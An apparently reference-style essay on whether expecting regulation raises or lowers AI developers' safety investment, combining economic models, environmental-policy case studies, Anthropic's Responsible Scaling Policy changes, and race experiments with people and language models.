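Breitscheidel and Gersbach give the American Clean Air Act of 1970 as a real case of hold-up. Industry claimed that the proposed emission standards would shut down factories, and in 1977 Congress weakened and postponed them. The government also delayed standards for cars of the 1989 model year. These episodes show that a regulator may retreat when an industry is unprepared. They are weaker evidence that firms stayed unprepared on purpose, because firms that had tried and failed to meet the standards would have made the same complaint. Breitscheidel and Gersbach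 also cite work by Weimann on a "cartel of silence" among engineers, who prevent tighter rules by not revealing what is technically possible. This example may be more relevant to AI, where regulators also rely on developers for information.

### Growing too large to restrain

A firm can also weaken a future rule by investing heavily in what the rule would limit. In the 1990s the Dutch government gave Schiphol airport an annual noise quota. The airport scheduled so many flights that it used up the quota by October, and the government let it exceed the quota because it could not credibly close the airport until January. *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy* (Dijkstra, 2002) begins with this case and then models a single polluting firm that can expand before the government chooses its rule.

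Suppose that at output x the firm's marginal earnings are 10 − x, or 14 − x if it builds a larger plant, and the marginal harm to others is x. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Dijkstra's. The best output for society is 5 with the old plant and 7 with the larger one. At these levels, the larger plant earns the firm an extra 36 and does an extra 12 of harm, so it is worth building for society if it costs less than 24.

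A regulator that limits output after the firm has chosen its plant will allow 7 units if the larger plant exists. The firm doesn't pay for the harm, so it builds the plant at any cost below 36. If the regulator uses a tax instead, it sets the rate equal to the harm from the last unit, which is 5 with the old plant and 7 with the new one. Expanding would raise the firm's tax bill from 25 to 49, so the firm expands only if the plant costs less than 12. A firm that foresees the regulator's response therefore invests too much under an output limit and too little under a tax. A regulator that committed to the right output limit in advance would avoid both errors.

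An AI developer that expects a limit on computing power might similarly build data centres early, believing that no government would leave them idle. However, the firm in Dijkstra's model invests in capacity and has no safety investment to cut. Whether an AI developer would cut safety work to pay for the data centres depends on how tight its budget is.

### A lead that lasts

Safety work takes time, and a coming rule can make that time more valuable. Suppose a government will cap the size of new AI models but leave existing ones on the market. Whoever is ahead when the cap takes effect is then likely to stay ahead.

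The worked model can represent this with one more cost. Let γ be the value of the lead a developer gives up for each unit of safety if the rule comes. As before, g stands for the private benefit of safety, c for its cost, q for the probability of the rule and D for the public benefit. With two developers that have responsive-rule anticipation, each chooses

s = (g + q(D/2 − γ))/c.

Each unit of safety saves the developer D/2 in later upgrades. Foresight lowers safety investment when γ is greater than D/2. With fixed-rule anticipation, D replaces D/2. The table uses the earlier values of g = 2, c = 1, q = 0.5 and D = 2.

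| Value of the lead lost (γ) | Both naive | Both responsive-rule | Both fixed-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

At γ = 1.5, developers who expect a responsive rule invest less in safety than naive developers, while those who expect a fixed rule invest more. Knowing only that developers expect regulation is therefore not enough to predict whether safety investment will rise or fall. If the rule became certain, with q rising from 0.5 to 1, developers who expect a responsive rule would cut their investment further, from 1.75 to 1.5.

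Expecting regulation also lowers safety after the rules take effect, because the regulator sets its floor 2 units above average safety. Developers who expect regulation eventually have to reach 3.75, whereas naive ones would have to reach 4. Neither developer gains a lead, since both cut safety by the same amount. With five developers the ratchet effect is weaker, and expecting regulation lowers safety only if γ is above 1.6.

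These results depend on γ, which is assumed in the model rather than derived from a race. Its size would depend on how the rule is designed. If existing systems had to meet the new standard to stay on the market, a developer that had rushed would lose some of its lead while fixing its system, and γ would be smaller.

Applying a rule to everyone may still not prevent a rush. *Caps, Taxes and Runs* (Maoz and Ruble, 2022) models a competitive industry in which a tax takes effect once total capacity reaches a known level. Firms normally wait for demand to grow before they enter, but as the tax approaches, many enter at once. The tax will slow later entry, which would keep prices higher for firms already in the market, so new firms enter until the resulting fall in price cancels that gain. The rush still happens, but is smaller, if the tax raises every firm's running costs equally.

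The rush can be large compared with the tax that causes it. If running costs are zero and firms normally wait until a project is worth twice its cost, Maoz and Ruble's formulas imply that a 25% tax on new capacity makes the price drop by 31% during the rush, and even a 1% tax makes it drop by 9%. Society loses because firms give up the chance to see how demand develops before investing. The model explains why firms hurry but not how this affects safety, because its firms do not choose how careful to be.

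### Landowners who cut early

The best-known evidence of front-loading comes from the US Endangered Species Act, which makes it illegal to damage a protected species' habitat. The restriction applies to a landowner's property only if the species lives there. Until it does, the owner can legally cut down trees that might attract it.

In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied the red-cockaded woodpecker in North Carolina. The bird nests in old pines, which are valuable timber. Federal guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and estimates of the lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 per colony. In Lueck and Michael's model, an owner cuts early if the expected loss from restrictions exceeds the cost of harvesting too soon. For example, an owner with a 10% chance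 of losing $200,000 would cut early if doing so cost less than $20,000.

Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots from 1984–85 and 1989–90. Owners harvested 385 of the plots between the surveys. Lueck and Michael measured the risk of regulation by counting the woodpecker colonies near each plot. They controlled for the age and value of the timber, the type of tree, the quality of the site and the type of owner. They then estimated the probability of harvest for plots with no colonies within 15 miles and for plots with 171 colonies, the average in the area where the birds were most common.

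| Age of trees | No colonies nearby | 171 colonies nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

Owners near many colonies also cut their trees younger. Going from 7 colonies to 171 lowered the average age at harvest by about 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that everyone cut slightly sooner. One owner, Ben Cone, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40.

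Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed between about 5,000 and 15,000 acres of suitable forest in the southern coastal plain, which under ideal conditions could have housed 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The range is wide because the threat of regulation is hard to measure. Counting only colonies within five miles gives the lowest figure, and the estimated effect on harvesting is then too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They suggest that restrictions may already have prevented harvesting on some plots that close to the birds. Woodpeckers also don't settle at random, so unmeasured differences between regions could explain part of the result.

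In a later study, Lueck and Michael (2004) found the same pattern in the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. By then the government had become less demanding. A 1992 draft manual halved the acreage required for each colony, and from 1995 an owner could protect an agreed number of birds in return for a promise of no further restrictions. The timing fits the theory that owners cut early because they feared a costly rule, and that a credible promise can reduce that fear. But other things also changed between the decades, so the timing does not prove the theory.

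In an earlier analysis, also called *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, Michael (1998) found that industrial landowners responded to the risk of regulation but other private owners did not. The assumption that they look ahead may therefore suit some members of an industry better than others.

Front-loading also occurs outside forestry. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that landowners developed their land about a year sooner because they expected habitat protection. Lueck and Michael cite a 1999 newspaper report that, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much in a few months as they normally did in a year.

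### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

Evidence from American power stations is less favourable to the theory. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that limited sulphur dioxide emissions from January 1995, beginning with 263 of the dirtiest generating units. Mine owners had four years to sell coal before the limits made it harder to sell. This could have produced what economists call a green paradox, in which suppliers sell more before a limit on pollution takes effect, so pollution rises in the meantime.

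*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested this with monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. It compared power stations facing the 1995 limit with others in the same states that did not yet face it, many of which were already under older federal rules. If the theory was right, coal should have become cheaper after the announcement, and the stations facing the limit should have burned more of it and chosen coal with more sulphur.

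The price of coal for immediate delivery fell by about 9% between 1987–89 and 1990–92, and the discount on high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. This is reasonable evidence that sellers reacted, although much of the price fall appears in the 1990 figures, before Bush signed the law. Di Maria and colleagues note that his administration had already proposed the law in the summer of 1989.

The power stations buying the coal mostly did not respond as the theory predicted. Overall, stations facing the new limit did not increase their coal use relative to the others. Among the stations facing the limit, those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market, without long-term contracts, bought about 14% more than the rest. But on that market, stations facing the limit switched to cleaner coal as early as 1991. They switched more in states where regulators had to approve a station's compliance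 plan in advance.

Di Maria and colleagues suggest several reasons why coal use did not rise more. Many stations already ran near full capacity, and it made little sense to expand an ageing plant for a four-year opportunity. Long-term contracts also kept stations from taking advantage of cheaper coal. The landowners could respond more freely because their trees were already standing. An AI developer may be more like the landowners. It can shorten a round of safety testing or move staff to other work within a few weeks, though it can't build a data centre that quickly.

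### Stockpiling chips

For AI, the closest parallel to early logging would be a developer that stockpiles chips before an export control cuts off its supply. A jump in orders between the announcement of a control and the day it takes effect would be fairly good evidence that buyers were anticipating it, especially if orders from companies it doesn't cover did not rise.

A rush to buy chips after a control on them is announced would be weak evidence about safety investment, because a developer can use the same chips to train a more capable model or to test an existing one. To find out whether the rush had lowered safety investment, a researcher would need to compare the compute and staff time devoted to safety before and after the announcement, or check whether testing periods became shorter. Comparing these developers with others that did not face the control would help separate its effect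 from the general growth of the industry.

An export control also differs from the safety floor in the worked model because it restricts careful and careless buyers equally. Early safety work therefore saves the developer nothing when the control arrives, so D is zero in the formula. If the control also preserves existing leads, with γ = 1.5, safety investment falls from 2 to 1.25. The model predicts a larger drop before an export control than before a safety rule that protects leads equally well, but chip orders alone could not confirm this prediction.

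## When does expecting regulation raise safety investment?

In the hold-up game, developers stayed unprepared so that a rule would cost too much to impose. A regulator may also drop a rule because developers are already careful enough that it would add little. A developer that foresees this may invest in safety early to avoid stricter requirements.

### Agreements made under threat

Governments sometimes negotiate with an industry instead of legislating. The European Commission, for example, reached agreements with European, Japanese and Korean carmakers to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a polluter that signs such an agreement because a legislature may otherwise impose a law. In the model, a single firm and a regulator can always reach an agreement that benefits both, and the firm generally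 cuts more pollution when the law is more likely.

An example with invented numbers applies this to safety. Each unit of safety is worth 4 to the public, and q units cost a developer q²/2. Society does best with 4 units, because any more would cost more than they are worth. A law requiring 4 units would cost the developer 10, which is 8 for the safety itself and 2 for paperwork that an agreement avoids. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, its expected cost to the developer is 5. To avoid that risk, the developer will agree to up to 3.16 units, which also cost 5. The regulator, which counts the developer's costs as well as the public's benefits, will accept anything above 0.84 units.

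| Chance of a law if there is no agreement | Least the regulator accepts | Most the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.31 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 3.16 |
| 80% | 1.47 | 4 |

Their bargaining power determines where they settle within the range. When the threat is strong, the agreement can reach the best level for society but may fall well short of it, as Segerson and Miceli also find. A naive developer would not sign an agreement because it sees no threat.

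When there are several firms, each would like the others to do the work, and Segerson and Miceli show that this can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study an industry that must meet a joint target to avoid a tax, and find that some firms still have reason to take part. Suppose five developers must together do safety work costing 12, or each will pay a tax of 5. Three of them can do the work for 4 each. None of the three gains by leaving, because the other two would then accept the tax of 5 rather than pay 6 each. The agreement can therefore hold if two of the five are naive and contribute nothing, but not if three are.

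### Doing enough to be left alone

A company can also act without negotiating. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a situation in which consumers who want a law must spend resources on political action, and companies can discourage them from doing so by voluntarily giving them part of what they want.

Suppose the costs and benefits are the same, but there is no paperwork and campaigning for the law costs the public 5. If the developer has done nothing, the law would bring the public benefits of 16, so a campaign is worthwhile. But if the developer has already provided 2.75 units of safety, the law would add only 1.25 units, worth 5, and the public has no reason to campaign. The developer spends 3.78 instead of the 8 it would spend under the law. If campaigning cost 10, 1.5 units would be enough to prevent a campaign, so developers provide more safety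 when campaigning costs the public less.

In this case, foresight raises early safety investment but lowers the final level of safety. A naive developer provides no safety at first, provokes the campaign and ends up providing 4 units, while a developer that anticipates the campaign provides 2.75 units early and no more. The public is equally well off either way, because in the second case it gets less safety but avoids the cost of the campaign.

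Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases. This is evidence that political pressure matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of expecting regulation. Members of conservation groups are also customers and neighbours, and a company might respond to them even if it expected no new law.

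The chance of a law may also depend on how hard the regulator works for it. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) takes this chance as given. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) lets the regulator raise it through effort, such as gathering evidence for legislators. The more a company has already done, the less the regulator gains from a law, so the less effort it makes. The next table assumes that achieving a probability p of a law costs the regulator 5p².

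| Safety provided in advance | Chance of a law | Developer's expected cost | Expected final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 45% | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.8 | 24% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 5% | 4.7 | 3.1 |

The developer does best by providing about 1.8 units of safety. Expected safety then falls from 3.2 to 2.3, but society is still better off because some safety is certain and the regulator spends less on legislation. Fleckinger and Glachant prove that self-regulation improves welfare in this setting.

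Fleckinger and Glachant reach the opposite conclusion if the regulator can negotiate an agreement before it turns to the legislature. Early action by the developer then weakens the threat of legislation that makes the agreement worth signing. If the regulator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can obtain about 3.6 units from a developer that has done nothing, but only 2.5 from one that has already provided 1.8. The order of events matters a great deal. They note that self-regulation raises welfare in an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, where the regulator tries to legislate first and offers a subsidised agreement only if that fails.

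### Fixing quality before the standard

A company that already leads on quality may want to influence how strict a standard is. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two firms that sell products of different quality. If the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator sets a minimum standard, the regulator chooses a weaker standard and society is worse off.

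Without such a head start, the standard works well. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), an earlier version of the paper, finds that both firms improve their products, cut their prices and sell more. Their combined profit falls because firms compete harder on price when their products are more similar.

The table below is this reference's own calculation for a textbook market of this kind, in arbitrary units. Customers differ in how much they will pay for quality, and cost rises with the square of quality. The regulator raises the minimum quality as far as it can without driving the weaker firm out of the market.

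| | Leader's quality | Follower's quality | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 25.3 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Regulator sets the standard first | 26.4 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Naive leader moves first | 25.3 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Anticipating leader moves first | 24.3 | 9.4 | 7.1 |

When the standard comes first, the leader improves its product to stay ahead of the follower. A leader that moves first and expects the standard instead chooses slightly lower quality than one that doesn't expect it. This brings its product closer to the follower's, so price competition reduces the follower's profit. The follower can then afford less improvement, and the regulator has to set a lower standard. Both products end up slightly worse than if the leader had not expected the standard.

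Lutz and colleagues conclude that long delays between when a legislature orders new rules and when they are implemented are dangerous, because they give the leader time to commit itself. This concern applies to AI laws only where regulators have yet to decide how much safety to require, since a developer can't weaken a requirement that the statute has already fixed.

### When a rule costs the rival more

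People often suspect that companies ask for regulation in order to burden their competitors. In the two-firm investment game, preparing costs 2 and late compliance costs 5. Suppose a developer that prepares alone also gains 3, because the compliance bill slows its rival and some of the rival's customers switch.

| Cost to a developer | If its rival invests | If its rival does not invest |
|---|---|---|
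| It invests | 2 | −1 (a gain of 1) |
| It does not invest | 5 | 0 |

Investing is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the rival does. Both developers invest, so the hold-up disappears and neither receives the gain of 3. Any gain above 2 would have the same effect. In the original game, a naive rival could prevent the rule by failing to prepare. Here an anticipating developer invests anyway, the regulator adopts the rule, and the naive rival loses 5.

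Regulators can add to an early mover's advantage. For example, the US programme Performance Track offered participating companies less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water discharge permits (Innes and Sam, 2008).

But a standard doesn't always help the safer company. In the textbook market above, the leader's profit falls from 2.4 without a standard to 1.6 with one, because the standard makes its rival's product better. A rule that only adds to the rival's costs would help the leader. So would a standard strict enough to drive the rival away, since the leader would earn about 3.1 with the market to itself. *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005) is named for this danger. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of a leading company's request for a standard if its competitors can't meet it.

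### Slowing down together

Companies may also want a rule because it binds them all. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When more firms share the industry's resources, they put more of those resources into speed.

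A simplified race, which uses invented numbers and is not the paper's model, shows how this works. Developers have equal resources, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total resources put into speed. If a developer wins, the chance of disaster equals the fraction of its resources that it put into speed. A safe winner gains 10, and every developer loses 10 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. With N developers, each puts (N − 1)/(3N − 1) of its resources into speed in equilibrium, which is 20% for two. The table compares this race with three ways of slowing down.

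| | A's resources for speed | B's resources for speed | Chance of disaster | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A slows, B doesn't respond | 10% | 20% | 17% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| A commits to slowing, B responds | 10% | 15% | 13% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| A rule limits both | 10% | 10% | 10% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Developer A loses by slowing down if B carries on as before. If B sees that A has committed to slowing down, B prefers to slow down too, and both earn more than in the race. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, reports the same result for the paper's own model. But after B has slowed, A would like to raise its speed again, to about 18% of its resources, so A's promise must be hard to withdraw. A gains more from a limit on both developers than it can from its own promise.

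With three developers, each expects to break even. With five, each puts 29% into speed and expects to lose 1.4. None quits, because the other four would still race and the one that quit would expect to lose 2.7. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can make a race between few firms safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but it makes a more crowded race riskier.

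Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may help explain why AI companies call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. Rules that bind every company relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company could therefore want regulation even if it is not public-spirited and does not expect the rule to hurt its rivals more than itself. Not every market has this problem, though. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may also deploy AI too slowly, because each waits to learn from its rivals' experience.

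This motive explains support for a rule much better than it explains early safety investment. In the simplified race, a developer that expects a common limit next year gains nothing by slowing down this year. It might lobby for the limit and continue at full speed until the limit takes effect.

### What AI developers have promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safety measures each required, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put those measures in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

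If developers wrote safety frameworks to make laws unnecessary, they failed. New York's law requires large developers to publish such frameworks, which the leading ones already did. This fits better with the idea that an early mover shapes the eventual rule. We can't tell whether the frameworks made the laws weaker, because without them to copy, legislators might have required more or passed nothing.

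In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

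These statements match the second row of the race table, in which one developer slows and the other doesn't respond. They are also what Segerson and Miceli's model would predict if Anthropic had come to think a strict law less likely. But competition alone could have led a company that had never thought about regulation to drop the promise. Companies also have a reason to blame rivals and the government for an unpopular decision, so their explanations are only moderate evidence of their motives.

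The promise may never have been binding enough to influence competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Anthropic has since published three more versions, all in April and May 2026. In the simplified race, B slows down only because it believes A will stay slow, and B has little reason to believe this if A can rewrite its policy within weeks.

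The parts that Anthropic kept are perhaps more informative. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, external review and a safety roadmap, with recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section. New York's law won't require companies to pause. A developer with fixed-rule anticipation would keep doing the work the law will require and feel free to drop the rest. However, publishing reports is far cheaper than halting development, so a naive developer under competitive pressure might make the same choice.

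Support for state laws is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law, and OpenAI adapted its governance framework to state laws. A law requiring a published framework adds little work for a company that already has one and more for a large competitor that doesn't. A desire to burden small competitors is a less convincing explanation in New York, where small developers don't have to register. The wish for a common constraint doesn't explain this support well either, since reporting duties do little to limit how fast companies develop AI.

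The White House Accord resembles the voluntary agreements in Segerson and Miceli's model because the government negotiated it with companies that might otherwise face legislation. In the model, mild terms like the accord's result from a weak threat of legislation or from the companies' bargaining power. The signatories may have already planned to take the steps they agreed to, in which case the accord would have added no safety investment.

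### Reputation, liability and conviction

Companies have many reasons to be careful besides expected regulation. Fleckinger and Glachant distinguish political motives from market ones, such as attracting customers, workers and investors who care about the environment. They separate the two by starting their model at the point where a company has already made every improvement that pays for itself. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, gives the example of pollution caused by inefficient production, where cleaning it up also saves money. An AI developer may similarly test a model because faulty products lose customers. Outsiders can't observe how much testing would pay for itself, so they can't tell how much of a developer's safety work is due to other motives, such as expected regulation.

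The motives predict somewhat different conduct. A company concerned about its reputation should favour safety measures that the public can see. One that fears lawsuits should concentrate on harms with identifiable victims who could sue, and do less about a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. A company acting from conviction should also do costly work that nobody outside will notice. One that expects a rule should match its safety work to the rule's content and timing.

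Concern for its reputation doesn't seem to have decided whether Anthropic kept its pause pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI laboratories worthless. Anthropic could have foreseen at least some of this criticism but went ahead anyway. The decision also counts against the view that conviction alone will keep a company to an expensive promise, although Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe that falling behind would leave the field to less careful developers.

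Conviction is still a plausible reason for the 2023 promise to pause, made more than three years before New York's law takes effect. At that time, a company had little known regulation to prepare for. A company hoping to shape future rules had more reason to act, but it could have published a framework without promising to pause. Expecting regulation therefore explains the form of developers' commitments, which resemble the reporting laws that followed, better than it explains how much they have been willing to give up for safety.

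## How far ahead do people and AI agents look in race experiments?

Motives are easier to separate in an experiment than in a company, because researchers set the payoffs and can change one consequence at a time.

### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of Han and colleagues' race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The 340 who finished each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

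In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

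At the end of the race, the winner, but not the loser, risked a setback and the loss of all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, each unsafe choice therefore added 10 percentage points to the winner's risk with the 90% cap and about 1 point with the 10% cap.

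Fernández Domingos and Han found the equilibria of a race with four simple strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. Always being safe is not an equilibrium under any of the caps, because a rival can be unsafe once, copy from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with the 90% cap, that rival earns about 99 points on average, while two players who are always safe earn 59 each. In equilibrium, both players are unsafe throughout with caps of 10% and 60%, but with a cap of 90% both start safe and copy each other, so they stay safe.

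People did not behave like this. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64% of the time with the 10% cap and 56% of the time with either the 60% or the 90% cap. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. The 10% group, which they added later, was somewhat less careful. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by having them choose between gambles, did not predict their choices in the race.

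The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among participants who had just been safe and were in an average position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival had just been unsafe. Position mattered too, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step a participant was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result is statistically significant only if the analysis includes the participant's first choice. For participants who had just been unsafe, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses. In the type of regression they had planned, the estimate for the rival's last move is smaller and just misses significance.

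Participants therefore seem to have responded more to the current state of the race than to the later setback, although their screens showed their own risk in every round. They may still have been looking ahead. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so someone far behind risks little by being unsafe, and copying a rival can influence its next move. The researchers asked participants afterwards what they had expected their competitor to do, but the paper doesn't report the answers, which would help show whether they were looking ahead.

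### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play this race, with the same model on both sides. They compared people with seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's lighter Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of these are small, cheap versions, although the paper's title calls them frontier models.

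The next table shows how often players chose the unsafe option. The first row comes from a simulation in which successful strategies spread by imitation, and its results closely match the equilibria.

| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
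| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the later risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly reacted. Claude Opus 5 reacted most, almost always choosing unsafe with the 10% cap and almost never with the 90% cap. It chose unsafe only a third of the time overall, so it must also have mostly chosen safe with the 60% cap, where the theory predicts unsafe choices. But being safe is still worthwhile under that cap if the rival is also safe, because two players who are always safe earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe earn 27.

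People varied much more than any single model did. Using only the first five rounds, a simple classifier identified 97% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's players but only 33% of the people, whose play overlapped with that of several models. The best predictor of play also differed between models. It was the rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5 and for people, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the risk cap for two of the Gemini models.

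A model may respond to the cap without having worked out what will happen later. Pham and colleagues gave another model, Qwen2.5-7B, a detailed comprehension test. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 17% of those that required it to calculate an expected payoff, which a player needs to do to weigh a later risk. Changing the instructions to describe the company's executive as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious also raised unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points among the models tested for this. A researcher could probably make a model appear far-sighted by changing its instructions in a similar way.

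Only the two small OpenAI models played in races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time, far more often than with two companies. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more competition. When GPT-5-nano had no instructions about risk, it chose the unsafe option 33% of the time in last place and 20% when leading. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

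### Models as regulators, developers and users

Neither of these experiments has a regulator. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with one regulator, one developer and one user, all played by the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large. In each round, the regulator decided whether to enforce the rules, the developer whether to follow them, and the user whether to adopt the product.

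The developer earns 4 if the user adopts. It loses 0.5 if it follows the rules, and 1.5 if it breaks them and the regulator enforces them. A developer that is sure the user will adopt should therefore comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above one-third.

An evolutionary model had predicted that users would usually adopt, developers would break the rules and regulators would let them. When GPT-4o played these roles, users mostly refused to adopt, regulators enforced the rules more often than predicted, and developers were divided. Some of these choices were mistakes. In half of the settings, a user earned 0.8 even from an unsafe product and nothing by refusing, so no belief about the other players could justify a refusal. Yet GPT-4o's users tended to refuse in these settings when enforcement was expensive.

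When users could make adoption depend on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o became more trusting and compliant, while Mistral Large turned to refusal and rule-breaking. GPT-4o did so even when enforcement was expensive, and Mistral Large even when it was cheap, the opposite of what theory predicts in both cases. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated less and less, while cooperation between Mistral Large's players fell at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that training data may explain such departures from theory, but they didn't test this.

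The study provides little evidence about anticipation in a race. It has a single developer and therefore no rival. The regulator also acts in every round, so the developer can learn from past enforcement without having to predict anything.

### How many steps people and models think

Other experiments directly measure how deeply players reason about each other. In one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 guesses 33, one who expects others to guess 33 guesses 22, and one who continues this reasoning indefinitely guesses zero. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people's first guesses are typically near 37. It also cites a 2025 study in which leading language models guessed around 18, which is between two and three steps of reasoning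 from 50.

Estimates for people are similar in other games. Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced the cognitive hierarchy model in 2004 and found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted many games. Zhang and Sarkar cite later work that estimates fewer than two steps for people and about three for models trained to reason.

Earlier language models reasoned through fewer steps than recent ones. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of model to six systems from 2024, including GPT-4o, and estimated averages between 0.4 and 1.25 steps. Showing the systems the results of earlier rounds raised the average above 1 for all six. By 2026, the four models that Zhang and Sarkar tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, could often follow ten steps when told how deeply their opponent reasoned. Their mistakes usually came from counting too few or too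 many steps, and rarely from miscalculating a best response.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. They were right 80% to 91% of the time in one game but less than 3% in another. When the opponent did not reason at all, the models usually recognised this but then played as though it reasoned several steps ahead, an error that matters for races against naive rivals.

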